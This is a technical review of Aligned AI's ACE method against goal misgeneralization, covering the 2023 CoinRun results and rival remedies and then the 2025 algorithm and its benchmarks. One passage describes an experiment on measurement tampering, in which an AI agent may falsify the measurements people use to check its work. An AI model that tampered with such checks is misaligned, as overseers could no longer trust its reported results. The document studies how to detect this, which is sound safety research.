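Armstrong and colleagues emphasized the first row. The ACE agent collected about a fifth more coins than the standard agent, though the phrase "more than four-fold improvement" may suggest that it collected four times as many. The last row makes the improvement look smaller, since more than two-thirds of the standard agent's failure rate remained.

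The multiple in the first row is also unstable, because it is a lead of 16.20 points divided by one of only 3.63. With the same results from the two trained agents, the improvement would have been almost ninefold if the right-moving baseline had scored two points higher, and about threefold if it had scored two points lower.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent owes its 3.63 points to skill at avoiding hazards. If so, those points don't come from pursuing the coin, and the fourfold figure compares the ACE agent's gain from both skill and a better goal with the standard agent's gain from skill alone. The standard agent is a fairer baseline than one that blunders to the right, because it is competent but has the wrong goal. The 12.57-point difference between it and the ACE agent is the best available estimate of the effect of changing the goal.

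In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues report that one of the 2022 study's authors called their scoring reasonable, despite the different baseline. This supports counting coins and comparing the count with a baseline, but it isn't an endorsement of the result or of dividing one lead by another.

Langosco and colleagues counted the levels in which an agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin. Armstrong and colleagues give only the share of levels in which each agent got the coin, so their 28.30 percent combines both kinds of failure. If most of the ACE agent's failures were deaths on the way to the coin, the method had found the right goal and the agent needed more practice. If it usually failed by finishing at the right-hand wall, the agent had kept much of the old goal. Errors in R₁, the reward function that ACE learned for the coin, are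 a third possible cause of the failures, but Armstrong and colleagues do not report how accurately R₁ recognized success in new levels.

### The missing ceiling

A score of 71.70 percent is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible score. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms could learn a nearly optimal policy for every level, given enough levels and training time. That suggests the maximum is high, but their levels always had the coin at the right-hand end. A randomly placed coin may be easier to reach, because the agent does not have to cross the whole level, or harder, because it may lie on an awkward ledge.

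To find the best achievable result, someone would have to train an agent on the randomized levels with the true reward. If that agent scored 98 percent, ACE would have closed about a third of the gap between the standard agent and the best achievable result. If it scored 80 percent, ACE would have closed about 60 percent, and the claim to have nearly solved the game would be much stronger.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of this kind for another purpose in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. It was not perfect, since a controller that switched between it and an ordinary agent could outperform it. The fairest ceiling for ACE would therefore be the score of an agent with the same starting skills and the same 100,000 steps of extra training, but trained on the game's own reward instead of R₁. The difference between that score and ACE's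 would measure how much ACE lost by learning from an estimated reward.

### Other explanations for the gain

The ACE agent got its extra training on levels with the coin in a random place. A level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent practiced on at least 100 such levels, while the standard agent had no such practice. Some of the 12.57-point gain could come from the practice rather than the new goal. A natural control would be to give the standard agent the same extra training with R₀, the reward for reaching the right-hand end. If its score stayed near 59 percent, practice alone could not explain the gain.

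Another control would be an agent trained briefly on random rewards. In one of the company's videos, the standard agent passes the coin and then jumps against the right-hand wall. Anything that weakened this habit and made the agent wander would give it a second chance to run into the coin. The control agent might therefore collect more coins than the standard agent without pursuing them.

Neither explanation is likely to account for the whole gain. A hundred thousand steps is very little practice for an agent that has already had 200 million. The two ACE agents also provide a partial control. Armstrong and colleagues do not state whether the two had equal practice, but if they did, they differed only in their rewards. The agent that pursued the coin alone did 6.28 points better than the one that also pursued the right-hand end, as one would expect if the reward was guiding them.

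The gap between the ACE agent and the standard agent is about 40 times the standard error of the difference, so luck in the choice of test levels is not a serious concern. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n levels is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.2 percentage points for each agent on 50,000 levels.

That calculation treats each trained agent as fixed, but retraining from a different random start can produce a different policy. Armstrong and colleagues report a single rate for each agent, with no measure of variation between runs. If retraining typically moved an agent's score by 5 points, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about 7 points, and a gap of 12.57 would be suggestive but not conclusive. If it typically moved the score by 2 points, the gap would be more than four times the usual difference between runs and very hard to attribute to chance. Langosco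 and colleagues got consistent behavior from ten runs of the standard agent, which makes the smaller figure more plausible for that agent. Nobody has published the equivalent for ACE, where the outcome could also depend on which 50 levels the agent explored.

All 50,000 test levels also involved the same change, a coin in a new place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies goal generalization much more broadly. It covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and presents a method for predicting an agent's behavior there from how it was trained. It starts from the premise that researchers know comparatively little about how a sequence of training stages shapes an agent's final goals. The ACE agent went through such a sequence, training first with the game's reward and then with R₁,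 and a test that moves only the coin cannot show what mixture of goals it ended up with.

### How much information the agent received

Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent uses "no new reward information in the new environment". This is accurate for the prudent agent, but not strictly so for the agent that scored 71.70 percent, because a person who picks the picture showing success gives information about the reward. The prudent agent achieved 6.29 points of the 12.57-point gain, so almost exactly half of it came without this help.

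One bit is still very little compared with scoring thousands of levels. Access to test levels was a larger advantage. In their main experiments, Langosco and colleagues never let an agent see the test levels during training. The ACE agent saw test levels at two stages, when it gathered images for its candidate rewards and when it practiced with R₁. The particular levels in the final test were new to it, but it had already seen levels with the coin in odd places. This is a reasonable problem to study, since many real systems can observe new conditions before anyone has scored their behavior there. But it is easier than the original problem, and the standard agent did not get to see test levels in advance.

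The experimenters' knowledge may have helped as well. ACE produced two candidate rewards, the same two goals that researchers had been discussing since 2021. Armstrong and colleagues do not explain whether ACE arrived at that number or they set it in advance. Other divisions were possible. Langosco and colleagues had to run an experiment to rule out the tall wall as the agent's target, and they found that the policy and the critic had learned different proxies. As with HappyFaces, it helps to know in advance that two is the right number, and the experimenters could recognize a correct split because they already knew the two goals.

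One could test this by asking ACE for four or eight candidates and checking whether "get the coin" was still among them. A stricter test would apply the method, with the same settings, to a task in which the experimenters did not know which features correlated in training would stop being correlated.

### Outside assessments

Outside researchers do not appear to have repeated the 2023 experiment, and they could not have done so exactly without the withheld algorithm. Shah and colleagues had reproduced the standard agent's failure in 2022, which is independent evidence that the problem exists but not that the remedy works. In 2025 the computer science bibliography dblp listed the paper by Armstrong and colleagues only as a preprint, which researchers can post without peer review. Kahn's *Fortune* article quoted the founders but no independent researcher.

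Later academic work on the same failure has mostly not discussed the claim. Trinh and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both studied remedies for goal misgeneralization, and Trinh and colleagues used CoinRun itself, but neither group cites the paper. Trinh and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study asking for help in this setting, although the ACE agent had asked for help a year earlier, if only once and before it acted. The missing citations are not evidence that the result is wrong, but they do mean that the claim has not had the scrutiny a solution to a well-known problem would normally attract.

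None of the commenters on Armstrong's forum post examined the figures. One thought the method resembled cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns a person's unknown reward function by interacting with them. This reader asked how ACE avoided the problems of that approach. Armstrong did not reply to the commenter who argued that any AI able to do science would notice both goals by itself. Armstrong has also concluded from his own argument that work on this problem makes AI systems more capable as well as better aligned. If he is right, developers will have commercial reasons to solve the problem, and a company selling a solution will face strong competition.

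### Remedies that need the true reward

Other researchers have tried different remedies on CoinRun and similar tasks. Their success rates are not directly comparable with ACE's because the tasks and scoring differ, but the methods can be compared by the information they need.

If designers can reward the agent on levels where the coin is not at the far end, they hardly need ACE, because even limited variety in the coin's position can be enough. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, it went for coins anywhere in the level.

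Regret-based training is for cases where few training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best achievable score and its own. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions in small grid mazes. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other also randomly edits the stored levels to create similar ones. In two of the three tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the task where cheese usually lay in the corner of the maze, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1 percent of the levels distinguished the two goals.

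Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the goals, and the best version succeeded in all three tasks at every share they tried above zero, down to 1 level in 100,000. But it used a program that solved each maze to find the best achievable score, which designers could not do for most real tasks. A more practical version estimates that score from the agent's best past result on the level. This worked badly in a task with keys and chests, where agents seldom reached a high score by chance, and the more elaborate regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When no training level distinguished the goals, as in the original CoinRun, the approach could work only if random edits to the levels happened to create some that did.

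Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong on the rare levels, and suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain there. ACE is meant for that situation, so the two approaches are more complementary than competing. A method like ACE could work out the candidate goals, and a regret-based method could look for levels on which they differ.

### Asking a mentor

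Trinh and colleagues let an ordinary CoinRun agent ask for help while it played. The helper, which stood in for a human supervisor, was the agent they had trained on randomized levels with the true reward. It chose the ordinary agent's next action after each request. The team tested each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at the same frequency of requests.

In one group of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold set from its behavior in training. All five of these methods did better than no help. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level.

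Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those from training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. But that version only matched an agent that asked for help at random moments, which clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty. Random requests probably came early enough for the helper to steer the agent to the coin.

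To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A controller given the raw image asked 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Another, given only the agent's internal representation, asked less often with a coin present (6.1 percent) than without one (13.4 percent). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many coins were. They conclude that the agent's network probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since ledges may have been an easier cue, but it fits the 2022 finding that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

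This helps explain why ACE might succeed where an agent's own uncertainty fails. ACE built its candidate rewards from images of the game, so it could find the coin even if the agent's policy had discarded information about it. The result also limits how far the forum commenter's argument applies to present systems. An AI that does science may notice that its goal is ambiguous, but a network with no representation of the coin cannot include it among its possible goals.

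The mentor approach needs far more help than ACE because someone who knows the right action has to be available throughout the game, whereas the ACE agent needed one answer before its final training. But the mentor approach does not depend on an algorithm listing the right goal in advance. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduced a public benchmark, with several kinds of task, for deciding when to ask for help. The agent has no contact with the expert during training and has to decide when to hand over control in unfamiliar conditions.

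### Readable policies and feedback from a language model

A person could also look for the wrong goal in the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. In a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, a reader could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. This check requires no new levels or rewards, but it only detects the fault and does not correct it. A tree that plays CoinRun from images would also be much harder to read than one for a simple grid.

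In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), Nait El Barj and Sautory tried to replace the human supervisor with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They used the maze in which cheese lies in or near the upper right corner. Two-thirds of the way through training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and samples of the agent's behavior, and asked what might go wrong. In 80 percent of queries, its output noted that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare 1,800 pairs of runs, and trained a reward function on the resulting preferences. They finished training the agent in the original mazes with this new reward.

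The method improved the agent's performance for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear during training, and made no difference for three others. One of the three was the smallest region, where the cheese was always in the corner, and this case corresponds to CoinRun. The method probably failed there because the agent went back to training in mazes where running to the corner always led to the cheese, so even a perfect reward function could not have taught it to distinguish the two goals. The ACE agent did its final training on levels where the coin was away from the right-hand end, so its access to those levels may have mattered as much as the algorithm that produced its reward.

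## How the published ACE algorithm works, 2025

Aligned AI had been promising technical details of its method since the tank demonstration. Some became public in September 2025 in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which gives the loss function, training procedure and settings for a version of ACE. Armstrong and Gorman wrote the paper with university researchers, and Aligned AI paid for part of the work. The paper appears to be the first full account of the algorithm.

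Readers still cannot tell whether the 2023 CoinRun agent used the same loss. In 2023, Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as an algorithm that uses unlabeled data and diversification and works with any kind of model. The 2025 method fits that description, but so would many others. Daniels and colleagues use the name ACE for a family of algorithms and present one member, which sorts images or texts into two classes. They report no CoinRun experiment and do not cite the 2023 paper. They describe DivDis and D-BAT, both from 2022, as developed at the same time as ACE, but nobody outside the company could see what ACE looked like in 2022.

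The published method could plausibly have produced the CoinRun rewards, since a reward function that detects whether a game picture shows success is also a two-class image classifier. Anyone repeating the 2023 experiment now has a reasonable substitute for its missing step. If the attempt failed, though, Aligned AI could fairly reply that the original algorithm was different.

### What the algorithm has to find

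Daniels and colleagues define concept extrapolation more narrowly than Armstrong did in 2020. A designer has labeled examples from one setting and unlabeled examples from another, and wants a classifier that applies the intended concept correctly in the new setting. When a spurious correlation is complete, the labels don't determine which concept is intended, so the researchers set an intermediate goal of training several heads, one for each concept that fits the labels. They call this diverse generalization. A person can then pick a head, as in DivDis, or keep them all and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

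Heads with different random starting values already differ slightly in their answers to unfamiliar examples, and ACE relies on these differences. If two concepts conflict on some of those examples, the differences should be largest there. ACE looks for the examples on which the heads come closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to disagree more strongly on those examples.

### One round of training

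HappyFaces provides a convenient example, with "happy" as class 1 and "sad" as class 0. Two heads can disagree in two patterns. In the pattern (0,1), the first head answers "sad" and the second "happy", and in (1,0) they answer the other way around. Three heads would have six patterns of disagreement, but Daniels and colleagues used two heads in all their experiments. Training repeats these steps:

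1. Train both heads to classify the labeled images correctly.
2. For each unlabeled image, calculate the probability of each pattern by multiplying the probabilities that the two heads give to their parts of it.
3. For each pattern, rank the unlabeled images by this probability and give the top k that pattern as provisional labels.
4. Train the heads on the provisional labels. On an image with the labels (0,1), the first head trains toward "sad" and the second toward "happy".
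5. Redo the ranking with the updated heads, so that an image can gain or lose its provisional labels.

Selection is all or nothing, so the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps does not work on the ranking itself. ACE instead alternates between adjusting the network with the selection fixed and redoing the selection with the network fixed.

The full loss is L = L_S + L_T. The first term covers the labeled images:

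L_S = (1/N_S) Σᵢ Σⱼ −ln pⱼ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here N_S is the number of labeled images, yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, and pⱼ is the probability that head j gives to that label. The second term covers the unlabeled images:

L_T = Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σ_{i in top k_g} Σⱼ −ln pⱼ(c_gj | xᵢ).

The outer sum runs over the patterns g. For each pattern, k_g is the number of images selected, c_gj is the label the pattern assigns to head j, and λ_g is the pattern's weight.

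The designer chooses k by assuming a lower bound on the mix rate. With 200 unlabeled images and a bound of 0.1, at least 20 images should be cross-type. ACE normally divides this minimum equally between the two patterns, so k is 10 for each.

Suppose the first head gives "happy" a probability of 0.3 for a smiling face marked "SAD", and the second gives it 0.6. The probability of the pattern (0,1) is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and that of (1,0) is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If 0.42 is among the ten highest values for (0,1), ACE selects the image. It then adds −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87 to the sum for that pattern and divides the sum by k. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the pattern's probability rises to 0.81 and the image adds only 0.21.

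Suppose the heads give an ordinary image, such as a smiling face marked "HAPPY", probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97. The pattern (0,1) then has a probability of only about 0.05. The image would add 3.03 to the sum if ACE selected it, but it ranks far too low to be selected, so it adds nothing.

The 0.87 in the example is also −ln 0.42, the negative logarithm of the probability used to rank the image. ACE therefore always selects the images with the lowest penalties. Daniels and colleagues call the resulting disagreement selective because the loss does not push the heads apart on the other images. They call it confident because the penalty reaches zero only when the two heads assign probability 1 to opposite answers.

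The same arithmetic applies if both heads begin by reading the words. If they give an image the same probability p, each pattern has a probability of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half, so the ranking favors the images the heads are least certain about. Those may well be the cross-type images, because a smile and the word "SAD" point to different labels. But if facial expressions don't affect either head's probabilities, the ranking will depend on something irrelevant, such as how legible the word is.

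### Choosing and raising the lower bound

The bound does not have to equal the true mix rate, but if it is too low, ACE selects few images and does not directly train the heads to separate the concepts on the rest. If it is too high, ACE has to treat ordinary images as conflicts. In a set of 200 images with a true mix rate of 10 percent, for example, ten images might show each conflict pattern. A bound of 0.5 would set k to 50, so ACE would select 50 images for each pattern, and at least 40 of them would have a wrong provisional label for at least one head.

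ACE raises the bound gradually during training. At step t of a schedule that lasts T steps, it uses

r̄ₜ = min(t/T, 1) × r̄,

where r̄ is the full bound. With 200 images, a full bound of 0.1 and a four-step schedule, k would go from 0 to 2, 5, 7 and finally 10 for each pattern. The heads first learn the labeled task and then disagree about only the clearest cases. This matters because training a network on its own provisional labels can reinforce its early mistakes. In the tests, the schedule helped most when the bound was higher than the true mix rate.

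In practice, ACE ranks unlabeled examples within each training batch rather than across the whole unlabeled set. For images, Daniels and colleagues used batches of 32 labeled and 64 unlabeled examples, so a bound of 0.1 gives k = 3 for each pattern. Even if the true mix rate were exactly 10 percent, with the two patterns equally common, about 37 percent of random batches would contain fewer than three images of a given pattern, and ACE would have to mislabel at least one image in each of those batches. At a true rate of 25 percent, this would happen in only about 1 percent of batches. Setting the bound well below the true rate is therefore safer than setting it just under that rate.

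A designer who doesn't know the mix rate can try several bounds and compare the loss on images kept out of training. If the bound is below the true rate, every selected image can be a real conflict, and the average loss can stay low. Above the true rate, some selected images must be ordinary, and the loss should rise. Daniels and colleagues suggest choosing the highest bound that does not raise the loss much. They also use the loss on held-out labeled and unlabeled images to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, so tuning requires no labels from the new setting.

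### When one kind of conflict is rare

The equal division between patterns fails if one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other. One dataset that Daniels and colleagues used contains celebrity portraits, with hair color and gender as the competing concepts. One kind of conflict makes up 49 percent of the unlabeled images and the other 1 percent. A sample of 200 would contain about two images of the rare kind, so a bound of 0.1 would make ACE assign that pattern to at least eight images that do not show it.

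For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant called the group-aggregated loss. It ranks all combinations of image and pattern in a single list and selects the top 20, regardless of pattern, so only the total number of conflicts has to match the designer's assumption.

This flexibility also allows pairs of classifiers that don't separate words from expressions. In the HappyFaces example, the "both" classifier labels every cross-type image "sad" and the "either" classifier labels every one "happy", so the pair produces only one pattern of disagreement. The standard loss penalizes this pair because it also requires ten images with the opposite pattern. The group-aggregated loss does not, because all 20 selections can have the same pattern. In the tests, the standard loss worked better on balanced data and the group-aggregated loss worked better on unbalanced data.

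Designers can also build in knowledge about which conflicts are possible. Daniels and colleagues did this in an experiment on measurement tampering, in which an AI agent may falsify the measurements that people use to check its work. The measurements could look good when the outcome was bad, but the agent never tampered when the outcome was good. The researchers therefore trained the heads on only one pattern of disagreement. When the heads disagree, the one that answers "bad" is the one tracking the real outcome, so nobody has to choose between them afterwards.

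### Why the heads might find human concepts

Many pairs of classifiers can fit the labels and disagree on 20 images, and most of those pairs would mean nothing to a person. Daniels and colleagues expect ACE to find meaningful concepts because of how the data is arranged.

A network represents each image as a point, with similar images close together. If it represents both words and expressions, the HappyFaces images should form four clusters, one for each combination. The boundary between the two words and the boundary between the two expressions then both run through the empty space between clusters. A head whose boundary cut through a cluster would make uncertain predictions for the many images near that boundary. ACE's loss falls as the heads' predictions for the selected images become more certain, so training pushes the boundaries away from those images and toward regions with little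 data. The mutual information penalty in DivDis, by contrast, does not directly reward certainty.

The argument assumes that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in sparse regions. Daniels and colleagues support this by citing the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that the world has natural categories that people and machines both tend to learn. The assumption is plausible for two written words or two kinds of vehicle, but less so for a graded concept such as age, because a natural collection of faces has no gap between the young and the old.

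One of the tests has this assumption built into its data. Lee and colleagues had tested DivDis on points spread evenly over four squares in a plane. Daniels and colleagues replaced the squares with four tight clusters, to resemble features with clear gaps between them, so the test cannot show how ACE would perform without those gaps.

Sparse boundaries also don't rule out every unwanted pair of classifiers. The "both" classifier separates one cluster from the other three, and its boundary can run entirely through empty space. The standard loss excludes this classifier and its "either" partner only because it requires both patterns of disagreement. To exclude them under the group-aggregated loss, ACE has to rely on the network's tendency to learn boundaries that are simpler or further from the data.

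### How D-BAT produces disagreement

D-BAT shares ACE's basic idea but applies it to every unlabeled image. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first learns from the labeled data in the ordinary way and usually picks up the easiest feature. The second has to classify the same labeled data correctly while disagreeing with the first on the unlabeled data. For each unlabeled image, it incurs the penalty

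−ln[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

multiplied by a weight α. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give different answers.

For the smiling face marked "SAD" with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the chance of disagreement is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and the penalty is 0.62. For the ordinary face with 0.95 and 0.97, the chance is 0.08, and the penalty is 2.56. D-BAT therefore penalizes agreement most heavily on images where both concepts give the same answer, whereas ACE would leave those images out.

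Pagliardini and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. The right answers on the new data are unknown, but the argument assumes that some classifier is right on both the old data and the new. The first network's error on the new data therefore cannot exceed its disagreement with the classifier that fits the old data but differs most from the first network on the new data. D-BAT tries to find that classifier. They prove that the second network learns shape in a simple case where color and shape predict the labels equally well, the first network has learned color, and color and shape conflict in all the unlabeled data.

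They train the networks in sequence because training them together was unstable, tended to produce more complicated solutions, and could miss the simplest solution, which might be the right one. But training in sequence works poorly when neither concept is much easier to learn than the other. The first network may then learn a blend of the two, because a boundary that uses both features stays furthest from the labeled examples. The second network then learns to oppose the blend, and neither network matches a human concept. ACE can train its heads together because the provisional labels are fixed targets at each step, so no head is trained against another's changing outputs.

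Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that mutual information, which DivDis uses, is the wrong measure of diversity, because by that measure two classifiers that always give opposite answers are not diverse at all. Lee and colleagues had presented the same property as an advantage of DivDis.

Each group is right about a different situation. DivDis wrongly penalizes a word reader and a smile detector when every unlabeled image is cross-type. But if a network can tell labeled images from unlabeled ones, perhaps by their lighting, it can read the words correctly in the labeled set and reverse its answers in the unlabeled set. D-BAT would accept this network as a new concept even though it still relies on the words. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning another feature.

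### When the right answer gets the best score

Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods by checking whether each one's loss is a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule gives every possible answer a penalty, and it is proper if no answer gets a lower penalty than the true one. Here the true answer is a pair of classifiers that match the two concepts exactly. If a loss is not proper, some wrong pair has a lower loss than the right one, so training that fully minimized the loss would not learn the intended concepts.

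They prove a proposition about each method for the case of two heads and a complete spurious correlation:

| Method | The loss on unlabeled data is lowest when | The loss is proper only if |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | The heads' answers are statistically independent | The mix rate is exactly the rate at which the two concepts are independent |
| D-BAT | The networks disagree on every image | The mix rate is 100% |
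| ACE | The heads are certain of each pattern on its top k images | The assumed bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true share |

The proofs are short because none of these losses can be negative, so each one is proper exactly when the correct pair of classifiers has zero loss.

For DivDis, the right pair reaches zero mutual information only if the two concepts are independent in the unlabeled data. If a share a of the images belongs to class 1 by one concept and a share b by the other, this happens at a mix rate of

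r* = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

When both concepts divide the data evenly, r* is 50 percent, but it can be quite different when the classes are unbalanced. In the celebrity portraits, for example, hair color and gender are independent at a mix rate of about 75 percent.

For D-BAT, a single ordinary image breaks the condition, because the right pair is certain to agree on it. The probability of disagreement is then zero, and the penalty is infinite.

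The right pair gives every real conflict a probability of 1 for its pattern. If the bound holds, the top k images are therefore all real conflicts, and ACE's loss is zero. If the bound is too high, there are too few real conflicts to fill the k places, so ACE has to select an image that does not show the pattern, and the right pair is penalized for classifying it correctly. The proof assumes that ACE ranks the whole unlabeled set together, so it does not cover chance shortages in batches of 64.

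With a bound of 0.1 and equally common patterns, ACE's loss is proper at any mix rate from 10 to 100 percent, while the other two are each proper at a single rate. This is an advantage for monitoring a deployed system. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, an earlier independent study of DivDis and D-BAT, recommended that new methods adapt to different unlabeled data. ACE does so through its adjustable bound, although the designer still has to choose a bound that holds.

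A loss that isn't proper can still work in practice, because training does not consider every possible pair of classifiers, and the wrong pairs with lower losses may be hard for a network to learn. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on pictures that combined a handwritten digit with an item of clothing. The two matched perfectly in the labeled data but were unrelated in the unlabeled data, giving a mix rate of about 50 percent, far from the rate at which D-BAT's loss is proper. D-BAT's better network still classified 94.8 percent of the clothing correctly, compared with 52.9 percent for an ordinary network. The weight α probably helps, since a small value keeps the disagreement term from outweighing the loss on the labeled data. Across their experiments, Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 1 down to one millionth.

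### Why a proper loss can still produce the wrong concepts

With a proper loss, no wrong pair of classifiers can have a lower loss than the right pair, but a wrong pair may have an equal one. Daniels and colleagues give ordinary training on the labeled data as an example. Its loss is proper because the right pair makes no mistakes on the labeled images. But two identical classifiers that read the word make no mistakes either, so the loss doesn't favor the right pair. ACE with a bound of zero reduces to this ordinary training, so its loss would be proper at every mix rate but would do nothing to separate the concepts.

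Ties remain possible with a higher bound. For example, there might be no sunglasses in the labeled images, but 20 people wearing them in a set of 200 unlabeled ones, half with the word "HAPPY" and half with "SAD". One head could classify images by the word, and the other could do the same but reverse its answer for anyone wearing sunglasses. Both would classify every labeled image correctly, and they would produce ten disagreements of each pattern, which is all that a bound of 0.1 requires. ACE's loss could fall to zero without either head learning to recognize a smile.

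Daniels and colleagues recognize this as a fundamental limitation, since heads can learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the labeled data. They suggest borrowing methods that make a network represent labeled and unlabeled data similarly. That would make it harder for a head to exploit a feature that appears only in the new images, such as sunglasses, but it could also hide a new feature that matters.

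*Unraveling the Key Components* proves more generally that diversity is not enough. For example, if the correct labels for two unlabeled images are both 0, three classifiers could label them 1 and 1, 0 and 1, and 1 and 0. Any two agree on at most one image, so they are as diverse as the theorem requires, yet none gets more than one image right. The theorem extends this to larger sets. For 200 new images, there can be 399 classifiers that all fit the labeled data, agree with one another on at most half the new images, and do no better than guessing.

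Success therefore depends on both the loss and which concepts the network tends to learn. The same study tested DivDis and D-BAT with different network designs and different earlier training. The second-best choice was 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate than the best, and increasing the number of classifiers from two to up to five did not make up the difference. The best network also depended on the unlabeled data. With one unlabeled set, D-BAT reached 89 percent accuracy using a simple network and 57 percent using ResNet-18, a standard image network. With another unlabeled set and the same labeled images, the simple network fell to 55 percent and ResNet-18 rose to 77 percent. The study did not include ACE, but ACE's loss also leaves many wrong pairs tied with the right one, so its results could also depend on the choice of network.

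## How ACE performed in the 2025 tests

To test how often ACE finds the concepts people want, Daniels and colleagues compared it with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training. On standard datasets, ACE generally did best when its assumed bound suited the data. On a task closer to AI safety, it beat DivDis but not the best existing method.

### Six datasets with a complete correlation

The main experiment used one set of artificial points, four sets of images and one set of texts, all with complete spurious correlations.

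| Data | Intended concept | Competing concept |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | Position along one axis | Position along the other |
| Clothing with digits | Top or bottom | Handwritten 0 or 1 |
| Vehicles with digits | Car or truck | Handwritten 0 or 1 |
| Birds (Waterbirds) | Land bird or water bird | Land or water background |
| Celebrity portraits | Blond or dark hair | Woman or man |
| Pairs of sentences | Contradiction or not | Negation word or not |

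For each dataset, Daniels and colleagues prepared unlabeled sets with mix rates of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. They ran each method three times from different random starts and tested ACE with assumed lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

Each method except ordinary training was meant to produce one classifier for each concept. The researchers used the correct test labels to match each classifier to a concept. This treats the methods equally, but a designer would have to match them without a fully labeled test set.

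The cost of choosing depends on the mix rate. Lee and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

Here Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. If two heads have learned their concepts perfectly, the wrong head errs on exactly the examples where the concepts conflict, so Δ equals the mix rate. For 95 percent confidence, about 35 labels are enough at a mix rate of 50 percent, but the number rises to almost 900 at 10 percent. Labeling only examples on which the heads disagree, as DivDis does, removes the need for most of these labels.

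ACE outperformed DivDis and D-BAT when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. The older methods did worse as the mix rate moved away from the one that suited their losses. This agrees with the earlier findings of *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. ACE's advantage is harder to quantify because Daniels and colleagues present these results in graphs, without a table of accuracies.

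On the birds, portraits and sentences, they judged each method by the combination of concepts it handled worst. By this measure, ACE with a bound of 0.5 was about as good as or better than every other method across the mix rates. This is better than the theory guarantees, since a bound of 0.5 is too high at mix rates of 10 and 25 percent. The gradual schedule for raising the bound partly explains this.

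DivDis classified birds more accurately than backgrounds, and hair color more accurately than gender. The labels fit both concepts in each pair equally well, and ordinary training favors background and gender, so nothing in the task explains the difference. A designer who wanted to classify backgrounds would have gotten the less accurate of the two classifiers.

The experimenters' choice of loss affects how far these comparisons can be trusted. They used ACE's standard loss on the three balanced datasets and its group-aggregated loss on the other three. This choice greatly affected performance, and a designer with only unlabeled data might not know which loss to use. At a mix rate of 10 percent, for instance, only one portrait in 500 would show a blond man.

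The researchers also tuned the weight of each method's disagreement term at mix rates mostly near 50 percent, then used that weight at every rate. This probably suited DivDis better than D-BAT, whose ideal rate is 100 percent. D-BAT's two networks also had to split the total training time evenly. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that their tuning was less principled for the older methods, so D-BAT in particular might do better with other settings.

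ACE's combined loss on held-out labeled and unlabeled examples predicted its test accuracy almost perfectly, which supports tuning ACE without labels from the new setting. For DivDis and D-BAT, how well the loss predicted accuracy depended on the mix rate.

### Waterbirds with a few exceptions

Real training data often contains a few examples that break a correlation, so Daniels and colleagues also used the original version of Waterbirds, which includes such examples. They trained both heads on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the variation between runs.

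| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
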